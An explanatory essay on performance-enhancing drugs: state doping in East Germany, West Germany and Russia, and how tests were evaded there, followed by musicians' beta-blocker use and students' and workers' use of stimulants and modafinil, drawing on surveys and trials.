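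Later research tried to improve athletes' confidence and composure. Gymnastics History describes tests of lysine-vasopressin, a drug based on a hormone involved in memory and attention, on 11 male gymnasts. Seven felt more hopeful on the drug than on a salt-water placebo. The three who felt less hopeful performed no better. In a double-blind trial of five gymnasts, a synthetic hormone fragment meant to regulate emotion seemed to help introverts most. Splitting five people by personality leaves groups of two or three, so these patterns could easily be due to chance. For gymnasts who trained well but faltered in competition, the researchers tried Substance P, a chemical messenger in the nervous system, and admitted that it had not met their high expectations. The programme clearly wanted steadier and more aggressive athletes, but it had far better evidence that steroids build strength than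 that any drug steadies nerves.

### How the state beat the tests

A cyclist who dopes alone has to weigh the risk of failing a drug test. The GDR could reduce this risk by testing its athletes first at its own accredited laboratory in Kreischa. From 1977, after the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive in Helsinki, every athlete gave a urine sample before travelling to an event with doping controls. Those who tested positive usually stayed at home.

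Because the body makes testosterone naturally, testers compared it with epitestosterone, an inactive relative, and treated a ratio above 6 as doping. A woman with 60 units of testosterone and 6 of epitestosterone would fail with a ratio of 10. An injection that raised her epitestosterone to 12 units would lower the ratio to 5, and she would pass. Jenapharm made epitestosterone for this purpose alone. As a last resort, officials could tamper with the samples, and Höppner reported in 1984 that he would personally swap weightlifters' urine after a competition. Franke and Berendonk found no positive test of a steroid-treated GDR athlete in any international laboratory after the Slupianek case.

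### Football and rivalry between states

According to Baltic Worlds, East German officials approved doping for the national football team and for clubs playing in international competitions, but banned it in domestic matches. This fits the view that rivalry between states drove the programme. The state had nothing to gain from doping when two East German clubs met, because one of them would win either way.

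The reason for the ban is less certain. Gymnastics History says officials wanted to preserve equal chances at home, but gives no source. Baltic Worlds, which draws on Stasi files, gives fear of exposure as one reason, because doping a whole league would have involved so many people.

Clubs broke the football rule. In October 1983 the Kreischa laboratory found that 13 players at Dynamo Berlin had taken amphetamines, and Höppner told the Stasi that every top club doped without permission. Coaches and club officials earned bonuses and status from beating domestic rivals. Athletes and coaches in other sports bought extra steroids on a black market, so orders from above account for only part of the drug use. Braun and Wiese add that officials regularly stretched their own limits on doping when they feared poor results abroad. This is stronger evidence of rivalry between states than the football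 rule, because it shows that the amount of doping changed in response to the competition.

### West Germany

West German doping began before the GDR's steroid programme. Erik Eggers, a researcher on a large study of the subject funded by the federal institute for sport science (BISp), dated the start of the doping to 1949 in BISp's *Zwischenergebnisse zu "Doping in Deutschland"* (2010). The two research teams' joint summary, *Zusammenfassende Darstellung zum Projekt „Doping in Deutschland von 1950 bis heute“* (2013), describes doping as widespread by the 1970s. Both teams agreed that the state had at least tolerated it (BISp, *Forschungsprojekt zeigt*, 2011).

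Spijkerman cites an estimate that the federal government spent 10 million marks on 516 studies of steroids, testosterone and EPO, and reports that coaches kept athletes who refused drugs out of important competitions. BISp itself may have been involved. Junge Welt (2013), a left-wing newspaper that was once the GDR's youth daily, quotes Eggers as saying that the institute had been a hub of doping research and that its deputy director had argued for steroids in 1977. Eggers says the researchers' serious problems with the institute began when they reported this.

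The Berlin and Münster teams disagreed about how to explain West German doping and could not write a joint account of their results. The Berlin team focused on individual responsibility, while the Münster team looked more at international pressures. Universität Münster's *Sport und Staat* (2013) calls the Cold War decisive. Braun and Wiese found that officials in both states excused doping by saying they had to restore "equal chances" because the other side was doping. Such excuses are weak evidence of motive, though, and Spijkerman reports the Berlin team's view that West German doping was not a direct response to the GDR's.

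Rivalry with the East probably helped West German doping spread, though it cannot explain why it began. The GDR won more medals than West Germany, the host, at the 1972 Munich Olympics, and its women won 11 of the 13 swimming events in Montreal in 1976. Spitzer, Eggers and colleagues identify 1976 and 1977 as the turning point in West German doping in *Überblick über die Ergebnisse zum Doping in Deutschland* (2013). The timing is consistent with a response to the East but does not prove it.

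### Russia, from Vancouver to 2026

Russia won only three gold medals at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver, four years before hosting the next Winter Games in Sochi. President Dmitry Medvedev called for the officials responsible to resign. At Sochi in 2014, Russia won 13 golds and finished top of the medal table.

In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, told the New York Times how he had helped athletes cheat. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. In two reports published that year, he concluded that the sports ministry had directed a cover-up with the help of the FSB, Russia's security service. When the Moscow laboratory found a positive sample, a deputy minister decided whether it should report the result or record it as negative.

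Foreign experts would be working in the Sochi laboratory, so the organisers needed another method there. Athletes supplied clean urine months in advance. At night during the Games, staff passed the athletes' samples through a hole in the laboratory wall, FSB officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and staff replaced the contents with the clean urine. McLaren's investigators found scratches inside bottle caps and found samples with more salt than a human body could produce. His second report found that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports were involved in the scheme or benefited from it.

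Russia's disappointing results at the 2010 Vancouver Olympics may explain the scale of the scheme, but Russian doping began earlier. In 2008 athletics officials suspended seven Russian women for submitting other people's urine for drug tests.

Punishing individuals proved harder than establishing that the system existed. The International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's Olympic committee in December 2017 and admitted selected athletes to the 2018 Games as neutrals. Two months later the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russians of doping at Sochi because the evidence against each was insufficient. In 2019 WADA imposed a four-year ban on Russia after finding that someone had altered data from the Moscow laboratory. The court halved the ban, which ended in December 2022.

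By then, Russia faced restrictions over its invasion of Ukraine, separate from those for doping. Because of the war, Russians could compete at the February 2026 Winter Games in Italy only as individual neutral athletes, without their flag or anthem.

### Who gains and who is harmed

In the earlier game, the same person stood to win the prize and suffer the harm. Suppose the prize is still worth 10, but a drug that always beats a clean rival now causes harm worth 6. Taking it changes an athlete's payoff by 5 − 6 = −1, so she refuses it whether or not her rival takes it. Now suppose a state decides instead, and it also values the victory at 10 but pays 1 for the tablets and secrecy. Its gain from doping is 5 − 1 = 4, so it orders the athlete to take the drug. If a rival state does the same, each state ends up with 4, compared with 5 if neither did, and each athlete suffers harm of 6.

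The athlete still has to swallow the tablet. If she thinks it is a vitamin, she does not weigh the harm. If she knows what it is, the threat of losing her place at school and her career can outweigh the harm. For example, she would accept harm of 6 to keep a place and career worth 8 to her.

GDR officials cared about harm to athletes when it threatened medals or secrecy. In 1984 Höppner reported that two athletes' livers were too damaged for them to continue in elite sport. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *East German Doping Detailed in Documents* (1991), officials kept giving steroids to a sprinter with liver damage because the relay team could not replace her.

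Empathy could have given doctors some reason to stop. Many told the Stasi that they found the treatment of young girls unethical, and Höppner's pity freed one sprinter. But Braun and Wiese found that internal protests regularly ended in disciplinary action, and that people could escape the system only by giving up their jobs. Such a system tends to keep the doctors who are willing to carry on.

Russia's scheme seems to have worked differently from East Germany's. Athletes who saved clean urine for later must have known at least part of the plan. For them, the state mainly removed the risk of punishment, while the drugs remained as harmful as before. Their doping was therefore closer to a free choice than to something imposed on them, though some may still have faced pressure from coaches.

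Between 1998 and 2000, German courts gave Ewald, Höppner and many other GDR officials, doctors and coaches fines or suspended prison sentences. Athletes have found it harder to obtain redress. By 2018 a victims' association listed about 1,500 people harmed by the programme (vorgänge, *Staatliches Zwangsdoping mit System*, 2018). Germany's second compensation law for doping victims, which has since expired, treated psychological pressure as irrelevant. Braun and Wiese point out that officials' threats to take away an adult athlete's school-leaving exam would not have qualified her for compensation. Gymnastics History describes a woman who first received steroids as a 12-year-old gymnast and now has severe joint damage. She received compensation under that law, but in 2019 the authorities rejected her claim for further support because they saw no proven link between the drugs and her injuries.

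## Beta-blockers among musicians and performers

Classical musicians have used beta-blockers since the 1970s. These heart medicines also stop a nervous player's hands from shaking, and musicians began taking them without orders from a state or team. East German researchers looked for a drug to steady gymnasts who trained well but faltered in competition, and found nothing convincing.

### How the drugs work

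A frightened person's body releases adrenaline and noradrenaline. Both attach to beta receptors, which are proteins on the surface of cells. Beta-1 receptors are mostly in the heart and make it beat faster and harder. Beta-2 receptors are common in the muscles, where adrenaline can make the fingers tremble, and in the airways, which it helps keep open. A beta-blocker occupies these receptors without switching them on, so adrenaline still circulates but has fewer receptors to act on.

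Researchers can measure a beta-blocker's effects on beta-1 and beta-2 receptors separately. Wheeldon, McDevitt and Lipworth (1994) gave eight healthy volunteers the beta-blocker nadolol and tracked its action on beta-1 receptors through the heart's response to exercise. They tracked its action on beta-2 receptors through the finger tremor and other changes that salbutamol, an asthma drug, produces.

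None of this directly removes the worry, which arises in the brain. An orchestral player who used to take beta-blockers regularly told the musicologist Jennifer Saltzstein that "you're not feeling nervous. But you still *are* nervous." Saltzstein interviewed 15 professional musicians for the study *Musical Performance and Biomedical Human Enhancement* (2026).

### What the trials found

In *Effect of Oxprenolol on Stage-Fright in Musicians* (James, Griffith and colleagues, 1977), a double-blind crossover trial, 24 musicians played after taking 40 milligrams of the beta-blocker oxprenolol and after taking a placebo. Two professional assessors judged that they played better on the drug. The improvement was greatest in the most nervous players and at the first performance. Players were probably calmer at the second performance, so there was less nervousness for the drug to reduce. An audition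 is more like the first performance, because a candidate usually gets only one chance.

Two other early trials, with 29 people in total, tested propranolol, the beta-blocker musicians use most. Experienced music critics, who did not know who had taken what, heard a significant improvement with propranolol. The researchers also tested terbutaline, which stimulates beta receptors instead of blocking them, and it made stage fright worse. These opposite effects are good evidence that beta receptors play a part in stage fright.

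*Stage fright in musicians* (1982) reports how evenly 22 string players played runs of fast notes, trills and vibrato (the deliberate rocking of a finger on the string). They took 100 milligrams of atenolol, another beta-blocker, or a placebo 6.5 hours before performing with or without an audience. On the placebo, repeated fast movements varied about 26% more in front of an audience than without one. On atenolol they varied about 7% less, a difference small enough to be chance. The drug therefore seems to have prevented the loss of evenness that an audience causes, but the result does not show that it made anyone play better than they could alone.

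The players on atenolol were as frightened before the concert as those on the placebo, but afterwards they reported having felt less fear while playing, perhaps because steadier hands gave them less to worry about. Adrenaline and related hormones in their urine rose twice as much as in the placebo group, so their bodies were still reacting to stress. The researchers concluded that beta-blockers relieve stage fright only by acting outside the brain. That is less certain for propranolol, which enters the brain much more easily than atenolol.

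These trials are small, and a concert arranged for research differs from an audition for a permanent job. Trials that test only one dose also can't show when a larger dose becomes harmful. Wheeldon and colleagues tested 5, 20 and 80 milligrams of nadolol and found that larger doses lowered heart rate more during exercise, which could hinder a singer or wind player in a strenuous passage. A drug that suppresses trembling might also interfere with vibrato. *Beta-Blockers, Stage Fright, and Vibrato* (Packer and Packer, 2005) describes negative effects in a professional violinist who took a beta-blocker for stage fright and high blood pressure.

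A professor of medicine told The New York Times that beta-blockers could cause shortness of breath or a slow heartbeat in people with asthma or heart disease, and that musicians should have a medical examination before taking them. Many musicians had not had one. The same article reports that 70% of the orchestral musicians who used beta-blockers in the 1980s got them from friends. One violist in the New York Philharmonic first got his from his father, who took them for angina.

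### Two surveys, 28 years apart

The two best-known surveys come from the International Conference of Symphony and Opera Musicians (ICSOM), which represents players in the larger American orchestras. The first, in 1987, was a general medical questionnaire that covered 48 orchestras and drew more than 2,000 responses, according to Beder (2015). John Beder ran the second in 2015 while making a documentary about performance anxiety, and published its findings in ICSOM's *The 2015 Musicians Health Survey Results* (2017).

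| | 1987 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians who answered | over 2,000 | 447 |
| Had used beta-blockers for stage fright | 27% | 70% |
| Of these, would use them for auditions | 72% | 90% |
| Of these, would use them for solos | not given | 74% |
| Of these, would use them for orchestral concerts | 4% | 36% |

The rise from 27% to 70% is probably exaggerated. Beder gives no response rate for 2015, but he heard from less than a quarter as many people as in 1987, and musicians who had struggled with nerves may have been more likely to answer a survey about them. If 2,000 people had answered in 2015, and the extra 1,553 had used beta-blockers at the 1987 rate, the overall figure would have been 37%.

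The 70% also counts everyone who had ever tried the drugs. Only 31% said they were currently using them, and another 36% had tried them but were not current users. ICSOM's report describes the 1987 figure of 27% in one place as the share of musicians who "reported using" beta-blockers and in another as the share who had tried them. If it meant current use, the share rose only from 27% to 31% over 28 years.

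Regular use of around 30% fits the little other evidence available. *It's not a virus! Reconceptualizing and de-pathologizing music performance anxiety* cites a study in which 30% of Australian orchestral musicians relied on beta-blockers. The figure appears to come from a survey of the country's eight professional symphony orchestras. The survey reached 377 players, about 70% of those eligible, so its results should depend less on who volunteered. Beta-blocker use may be rarer outside such orchestras. *The occurrence of performance anxiety among musicians* reports that 16.5% of 302 musicians said anxiety impaired their playing, but few used drugs or alcohol.

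### Auditions and concerts

If competition drives the use of beta-blockers, musicians should take them more often for auditions than for concerts. The 2015 ICSOM survey results are consistent with this. About 63% of all respondents had tried the drugs and would consider them for an audition, compared with 25% for an orchestral concert.

But an audition is also more frightening than a concert, even without competitors. Solos help to separate the effect of fear from that of competition, because a soloist is exposed but has no direct rival on stage. About 52% had tried the drugs and would consider them for a solo. Most of the gap between concerts and auditions therefore appears without any rival, and competition might account for the remaining 11 points.

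Those answers are about what musicians would consider doing. In *Perceptions and Prevalence of Anxiolytic Medication Usage for Performance Enhancement Among Musicians*, Kuwabara, Miller Olson and Stanek (2024) asked 311 American musicians what they did, and found a smaller gap, with 57% taking beta-blockers for auditions and 51% for performances. Only 19% took them for solos, perhaps because few orchestral players perform many.

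### Pressure to follow

Saltzstein chose woodwind players because their auditions are among the most competitive. Her interviewees said that one opening for a flautist or clarinettist can draw 150 to 200 highly trained applicants. The first round may leave only ten. Judges listen for mistakes in that round, so a drug that makes a player more consistent is especially useful then.

Suppose 150 equally good candidates compete for a job worth $1 million more to each of them than their next best option. Each has one chance in 150, worth about $6,700. If 149 of them take a beta-blocker and nerves halve the remaining candidate's chance, it is worth only about $3,300. The pills cost far less than the difference, so she has reason to take them even if she dislikes how they make her feel. If nobody took them, each candidate would have the same chance as if everyone did, without the side effects. This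 is the doping dilemma with a very cheap drug, which makes it harder to escape.

Real candidates, unlike those in this example, are not all equally nervous. The trial by James and colleagues found the largest gains in the most nervous players, so a calm player has little to gain. If a calm player beats an equally skilled but nervous rival seven times in ten, and the drug removes the effect of the rival's nerves, the calm player's wins fall to five in ten, and taking the same drug would not raise them again. When equally matched cyclists all take EPO, their chances against each other stay the same, but beta-blockers take an advantage away from people who were born calm or learned to be.

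As in cycling, performers' beliefs about their rivals matter because nobody can see who has taken a pill. *The Ethics and Legality of Beta Blockers for Performance Anxiety* cites a 2006 radio interview in which the principal oboist of a major orchestra guessed that at least 90% of classical musicians used beta-blockers. The Strad, a magazine for string players, reports a violin teacher's estimate of 80 to 90% before auditions but calls the evidence anecdotal. Both guesses are well above the 57% that Kuwabara and colleagues found for auditions. Most of Saltzstein's interviewees also assumed that their rivals were "on something". A conservatory professor told her that students often asked about the drugs because they did not want to be the only nervous person in the room.

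Several of the musicians who had used beta-blockers did not enjoy playing on them because they felt flat or missed the adrenaline. Some had stopped. Others had never started, one of them out of loyalty to earlier generations who had managed without drugs. So musicians do face pressure to use beta-blockers, but not all of them do.

### The ban in aiming sports

An archer who took the same pill would risk a ban. WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* (2025) lists beta-blockers as a separate class, banned only in particular sports. According to the Athletics Integrity Unit, which runs anti-doping for track and field, these are sports in which the drugs may improve control or steadiness. The South African Institute for Drug-Free Sport says the ban applies at all times in archery, shooting and some underwater sports, and only during competitions in golf, darts, billiards, mini-golf and motor racing. Since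 2025 beta-blockers have been allowed in every ski and snowboard discipline, according to UK Anti-Doping.

Beta-blocker use in golf before the ban looked much like it does in music now. Saltzstein quotes the golfer Greg Norman, who said in 2012 that many players in his day were on beta-blockers, "trying to take the nerves out of the game", and that nobody openly admitted it. Golf now allows the drugs only for players with a diagnosed medical need.

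One reason to treat music differently from archery is that an archery contest may be partly a test of nerve, whereas an orchestra wants to know how well someone will play for the next 30 years. If the weekly concerts are less frightening than the audition, a drug that removes the effect of nerves could help the orchestra choose the better player. But if the job itself demands composure, as a principal oboist's does, the drug hides a relevant weakness.

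The other reason is that nobody has the power to enforce a ban. Anti-doping laboratories can detect beta-blockers, so orchestras could in principle test candidates. But musicians have no equivalent of WADA, and their code for auditions is voluntary and doesn't mention drugs.

### Enhancement or treatment

Most musicians don't think of beta-blockers as doping. In the survey by Kuwabara and colleagues, 32% called them performance-enhancing and fewer than 10% thought using them unethical. One of Saltzstein's interviewees compared them to her asthma inhaler, and another to the neck strap that takes the weight of a clarinet. The drug lets people play in public as well as they do in the practice room, without adding to their technique, and the measurements of the 22 string players support this.

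It is harder to say whether beta-blockers treat an illness in these cases. Saltzstein argues that performance anxiety is not a recognised disorder and that some nervousness is normal. Kinney, Saville and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Interventions for Music Performance Anxiety*, point out that the current American manual of psychiatric diagnoses classifies it as a form of social anxiety disorder. They estimate that 16.5% to 60% of musicians have debilitating performance anxiety, and that 24% to 33% of those also meet the criteria for social anxiety disorder. Together, these ranges imply that between 4% and 20% of all musicians meet the criteria. Even 20% is well below the share who take beta-blockers for auditions, so for many of them the drug is an enhancement.

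Musicians' use of the drugs doesn't look much like treatment either. Saltzstein reports that some share their prescriptions. She also reports that the psychologist Dianna Kenny, who developed a standard questionnaire on musicians' anxiety, recommends beta-blockers only for short periods and under medical supervision. Saltzstein would prefer doctors to offer cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to change the thoughts that feed their fear. She considers it as effective as beta-blockers, with longer-lasting effects. Kinney and colleagues are more cautious. They reviewed 40 studies of treatments for musicians, most of them psychological, and found the results encouraging but the studies too small and weak to support firm recommendations.

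The label has little effect on the pressure. A nervous candidate is at the same disadvantage against steady-handed rivals whether or not those rivals are patients. Saltzstein likewise doubts that the philosopher Allen Buchanan's proposal for a safe, regulated supply of enhancement drugs would change anything at auditions, because everyone would still assume that everyone else had taken them.

Audiences may gain when a fine player who used to freeze can finally perform. The drug can also make a player bolder, as it did for one of Saltzstein's interviewees, who used to choose cautious speeds because they couldn't trust their hands. But audiences may also lose something, because as more people play without errors, judges and listeners come to expect it, and an unusual interpretation that risks a wrong note becomes harder to justify. Some of the musicians worried this was already happening, though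 they also blamed edited recordings.

Beta-blocker use is now spreading to interviews for highly paid jobs. Saltzstein fears that applicants will come to assume, as musicians do, that their rivals have taken something. She adds that someone who needs the drug to get a stressful job may still need it to do the job.

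## Stimulants and modafinil at work and in study

Some healthy students and office workers take prescription drugs to concentrate better or work longer. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamines (such as Adderall) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, awake. Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use*, describe the gains for healthy users as small to moderate.

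### How many people take them

Researchers have surveyed students more than any other group. *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs"* (Jones and Newton, 2024) pooled ten surveys of British students, none with a representative sample. For *Swiss University Students' Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement* (2015), Maier, Liakoni and colleagues emailed 29,282 students, and about a tenth took part. Sattler and colleagues chose students at random from four German universities.

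Surveys of working people are rarer. *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* (Franke, Bagusat and colleagues, 2013) reports a questionnaire given to surgeons at five conferences. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* (Dietz, Soyka and Franke, 2016) reports a poll on the website of Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, and cites a poll of readers of the journal Nature and surveys by DAK, a German health insurer. *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement* (Brand and Koch, 2016) cites a survey of German university teachers.

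| Group and year | Sample | Question | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German students, 2011 | 2,877 | Ever took prescription drugs to think better | 2.8% | Sattler and colleagues |
| British students, ten surveys to 2022 | 4,997 | Ever took methylphenidate, dexamfetamine or modafinil without a prescription | 6.9% | Jones and Newton |
| Swiss students, 2015 | 3,056 | Ever took prescription drugs to think better | 12% | Maier and colleagues |
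| Surgeons, 2011 | 957 | Ever took prescription or illegal drugs to think better | 8.9% | Franke and colleagues |
| Surgeons, 2011 | 1,105 | Same, by randomised response | 19.9% | Franke and colleagues |
| German university teachers, by 2016 | "large" | Ever took an enhancement | 1% | Brand and Koch |
| Nature readers, 2008 | 1,400 | Ever took methylphenidate, modafinil or beta-blockers to think better | 20% | Dietz and colleagues |
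| Handelsblatt readers, 2014 | 954 | Ever took prescription or illegal drugs as an enhancement | 19.0% | Dietz and colleagues |
| German employees, 2015 | 5,000 | Ever took drugs to think better | 3.3% | Dietz and colleagues |

### Why the figures differ

The polls of Nature and Handelsblatt readers were open to anyone who clicked on a link, so, like the 2015 survey of musicians, they may overstate use. Of the 1,021 people who took the Handelsblatt poll, the researchers excluded 67 with diagnosed ADHD or depression. The random sample of German students gave one of the lowest estimates of use.

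Surveys also count different drugs. The Handelsblatt figure of 19.0% includes cocaine, ecstasy and antidepressants. Only 5.1% had taken Ritalin, 3.3% Adderall and 2.3% modafinil, so at most about 11% had tried any of these three. Adding coffee, cola and other legal products raises the total to 88.0%. In *To Dope or Not to Dope* (2013), 13.8% of 6,275 Swiss students had tried to improve their academic performance with drugs, but that count included alcohol and cannabis taken to relax or sleep. Only 4.1% had taken methylphenidate. Dietz and colleagues cite a review in which 5% to 35% of American college students had misused stimulants in the past year, but DRZE's *Stimulant abuse by students in the USA* warns that few such studies separate students who wanted to work better from those who wanted pleasure.

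Lifetime figures can make past drug use look current. Among the surgeons, 8.9% had ever taken a drug to think better, 3.0% had done so in the past year and 0.8% in the past week. The average surgeon in the survey was 43, but users had started at 24 on average. Many probably began as students, so the lifetime figure is weak evidence of competition between surgeons. Modafinil users had started later, at nearly 36 on average, but there were only 21 of them.

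Direct questions probably miss some users. When the surgeons also answered a randomised-response question, which used the same kind of birthday device as the 2011 survey of athletes, the estimate more than doubled to 19.9%. Careless answers can inflate such estimates, but about 27% of the surgeons would have had to answer at random to explain the whole increase. Jones and Newton describe a British study in which 3.7% of students admitted use when asked directly, while indirect methods gave estimates of 7% and 16.6%.

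### Whether use is growing

Jones and Newton found signs that use rose among British students over about a decade, but the trend was not statistically significant. Newton (2024), in *Student cognitive enhancement with non-prescribed modafinil*, estimates that about 10% of British students use modafinil. This nearly matches the 9.9% that Jones and Newton found in the five surveys that asked about each drug, so it may not be independent evidence.

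The DAK surveys don't show whether nonmedical drug use grew among German employees. In the first survey, in 2009, about 5% of respondents had taken something to improve their performance or well-being without medical need. In 2015, 3.3% had taken drugs to think better and 4.7% to improve their mood or reduce anxiety. Some people may have done both, so the 2015 total could be anywhere from 4.7% to 8.0%, which is consistent with no change or with growth of more than half. The response rate also rose from 15% to 49%, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

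Royal Society (2025) cites a study of 15 countries in which stimulant use by people without a diagnosis was highest in the United States, at 21.6%. The study used the Global Drug Survey, an online questionnaire, and found rising use across the countries. Scientific American (2018) reports that Larissa Maier, one of the researchers, acknowledged that people who answer the survey are more interested in drugs than the general population, but said that studies of the general population find similar rates. In Germany, however, a study of 6,000 members of the public found that only 1.5% had taken prescription drugs for enhancement in the past year, and antidepressants accounted for two thirds of that use.

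More adults now get these drugs on prescription. According to the Royal Society, 2022/23 was the first year since records began in 2015 in which more adults than children did. Most of these adults presumably have a diagnosis, so the increase is not itself a rise in enhancement, but it does make the tablets easier for friends and relatives to get. Only 4% of the users in the Global Drug Survey had their own prescription.

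These surveys don't include separate results for people at technology or AI companies, so they can't show whether drug use is unusually common there. The Handelsblatt readers may be the closest comparison. They worked 49 hours a week on average, but those who worked longer hours were no more likely to have taken prescription or illegal drugs.

### Experiments on what peers do

Surveys cannot show whether people take drugs because their rivals do, since friends often share habits for other reasons. In a *vignette experiment*, researchers randomly vary the details of a short story and ask each participant what they would do in it. Sattler, Forlini and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement*, gave 1,742 German students a story about a student with an important exam who learns of a drug that improves academic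 performance. Depending on the version, none, half or all of the student's classmates used such drugs. Participants rated how willing they would be to take the drug, from 0 (under no circumstances) to 9 (in every case). Willingness was 25% higher when half the classmates used the drugs than when none did, and 55% higher when all did.

The 2014 experiment by Sattler and colleagues used a similar story but asked about friends and acquaintances. Willingness to take the drugs was 29% higher when half of them used the drugs and 32% higher when all did. It rose by about as much when the drug tripled the amount a student could memorise instead of adding 5%.

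These percentages start from a low base. The average rating in the 2014 experiment was 1.08, so having all their friends use the drug raised participants' ratings by only about 0.3 points. Nearly two thirds of the participants in each experiment chose zero. Suppose 5% of students would take a drug if nobody else did, and that actual use rose as much as willingness did in the 2013 experiment. Fewer than 8% would then take it if everyone else did, which is far from a doping dilemma.

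Modafinil's limited use is more surprising because the drug is cheap. Jones and Newton report that it costs less than 50 pence a dose on the British black market. If students believed that it reliably won them better marks than their rivals, it should have spread much further. Most may doubt that it works, fear side effects or think it wrong. In the 2014 experiment, students who considered enhancement immoral were much less willing to use the drug.

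The effect of peers may not come from competition either. A drug that everyone takes may look safer, more effective or more acceptable. In the 2013 experiment, students were most willing to take the drug when all their classmates used it, but they did not find it significantly more acceptable then than when none did, which is some evidence against acceptability as the explanation. Neither experiment varied whether marks depended on beating other students. If peers' use had a larger effect when marks did depend on it, that would be much stronger evidence of rivalry.

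The 2013 experiment also varied the student's rank. Willingness was about 45% lower when the student was in the top 5% than in the bottom 5%, which suggests that participants saw the drug mainly as a way to catch up. Likewise, in the earlier game between a favourite and an underdog, the underdog has a reason to dope first.

Brand and Koch tested students' real beliefs about their peers instead of imagined ones. They told some of 231 German students that more than 50% of students used caffeine pills to study, told others that 5% did, and gave the rest no number. Willingness to take the pills did not differ significantly between the groups. But the peer effect in the 2014 experiment was only about 0.14 standard deviations, and a study with about 77 people per group would usually miss an effect that small.

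On average, students who were given no figure thought 38% of students had used caffeine pills, whereas the best available estimate was about 10%. A student may therefore feel pressure from rivals who have taken nothing.

### The reasons users give

Brand and Koch cite a study in which German students' main motives for taking drugs included fear of being at a disadvantage if they did not. This fear is a form of indirect pressure, but the students also wanted to concentrate better and relieve stress.

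In the Handelsblatt poll, 155 users of prescription or illegal drugs gave their reasons, and could choose more than one.

| Reason | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Tiredness | 72.3% |
| Stress or pressure to perform | 60.6% |
| To improve mood | 45.8% |
| Curiosity | 31.0% |
| To appear confident | 29.0% |
| Deadlines | 28.4% |

Curiosity most distinguished these users from people who took only coffee and similar products, followed by wanting a better mood and a confident appearance. Pressure to perform and deadlines had smaller effects. Tiredness did not distinguish the two groups, because both gave it as a reason. The listed reasons did not include rivals, and a deadline can come from a manager, a client or the person's own delays.

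Among the surgeons, each extra point of work pressure on a six-point scale was associated with about 30% higher odds of having taken a drug. The figure for pressure in private life, which need not involve a rival, was about 25%. The number of hours worked made no significant difference.

Users in England interviewed for *It Was Me on a Good Day* said that most of their peers did not take the drugs, and that non-users were better organised and more focused. The pressure on these users seems to have come from feeling behind people who did not need the drugs, rather than behind people who took them. The three who had also used the drugs in North America said use was widespread there, so indirect pressure may be stronger on some campuses than others.

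### Rules, employers and compulsion

A ban may work even without punishment. In the 2013 experiment, students were about 29% less willing to take the drug if their university banned it without a penalty, and 35% less willing if the penalty was failing the exam, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The doping game predicts that a ban with no penalty has no effect, so the ban probably works by marking the drug as cheating. Jones and Newton note that British universities' policies on academic integrity and drug misuse do not mention these drugs, although chess and competitive video gaming ban them.

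Employers' efforts to raise productivity may lead to direct coercion or to unspoken expectations that staff will use enhancements, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work. Managers may use enhancements themselves, and employees who refuse may face discrimination. The 2019 review *Neuroethical issues in cognitive enhancement* also lists coercion as a concern, along with widening disparities in society.

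There is little evidence that an employer's recommendation alone would persuade many people to use these drugs. Sattler and colleagues cite a survey in which 5.7% said they would use them if an employer recommended them, and 7.5% if friends used them. In their own 2014 experiment, other people's suggestions had no effect. An employer who can withhold promotion has more influence than one who only makes suggestions, but neither study tested that.

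The case for requiring workers to take a drug is strongest in jobs where mistakes can kill people. Surgeons already have to take precautions to protect their patients. If a safe drug reliably prevented errors by tired surgeons, refusing it might look like refusing to wash one's hands. Patients would benefit even if every surgeon took it.

The case for requiring workers to take a drug depends largely on whether it improves their performance. Franke and colleagues say that stimulants and modafinil can reduce the effects of sleep loss but have no consistent benefit for rested people. OSHwiki warns that they may improve performance on some tasks while worsening it on others, and that overconfidence could be dangerous in critical decisions. Even an effective drug might be the wrong remedy for exhausting shifts, because the employer could reduce errors by changing the shifts. The case for requiring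 it is therefore stronger in an emergency with nobody to take over than in a hospital that is always short of staff. Some armed forces already make modafinil available to combat troops under medical supervision. Civilian shift workers in the European Union have had less access to it since 2011, when the European Medicines Agency ended its approved use for sleep problems caused by shift work.

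## What stimulants and modafinil do to judgment and risk-taking

Whether stimulants and modafinil help healthy people think better depends on the task and on how much sleep those people have had. The drugs may also change how confident people are in their answers and how willing they are to take risks, which could matter more to an executive or a commander than a better memory.

### How the drugs act

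Dopamine and noradrenaline are chemical messengers in the brain involved in motivation and alertness. After a nerve cell releases them, transporter proteins carry them back inside. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues explain in *Not so smart?* (2023) that methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline transporter, so more of both messengers stays active. Dextroamphetamine, a form of amphetamine, does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks dopamine transport and affects noradrenaline and other messengers, but researchers understand it less well.

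*Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Mixed Amphetamine Salts* (Ilieva, Boland and Farah, 2013) describes the relationship between dopamine and mental performance as an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate levels. A drug that raises dopamine would therefore help someone who starts with too little and hinder someone who is already near the peak.

### The knapsack experiment

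Bowman and colleagues tested the drugs on a puzzle much harder than most laboratory tests. They recruited 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 for four sessions, at least a week apart. Each person took 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil and a placebo, one at each session, in an order that varied between groups. The trial was double-blind, with identical-looking capsules. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe.

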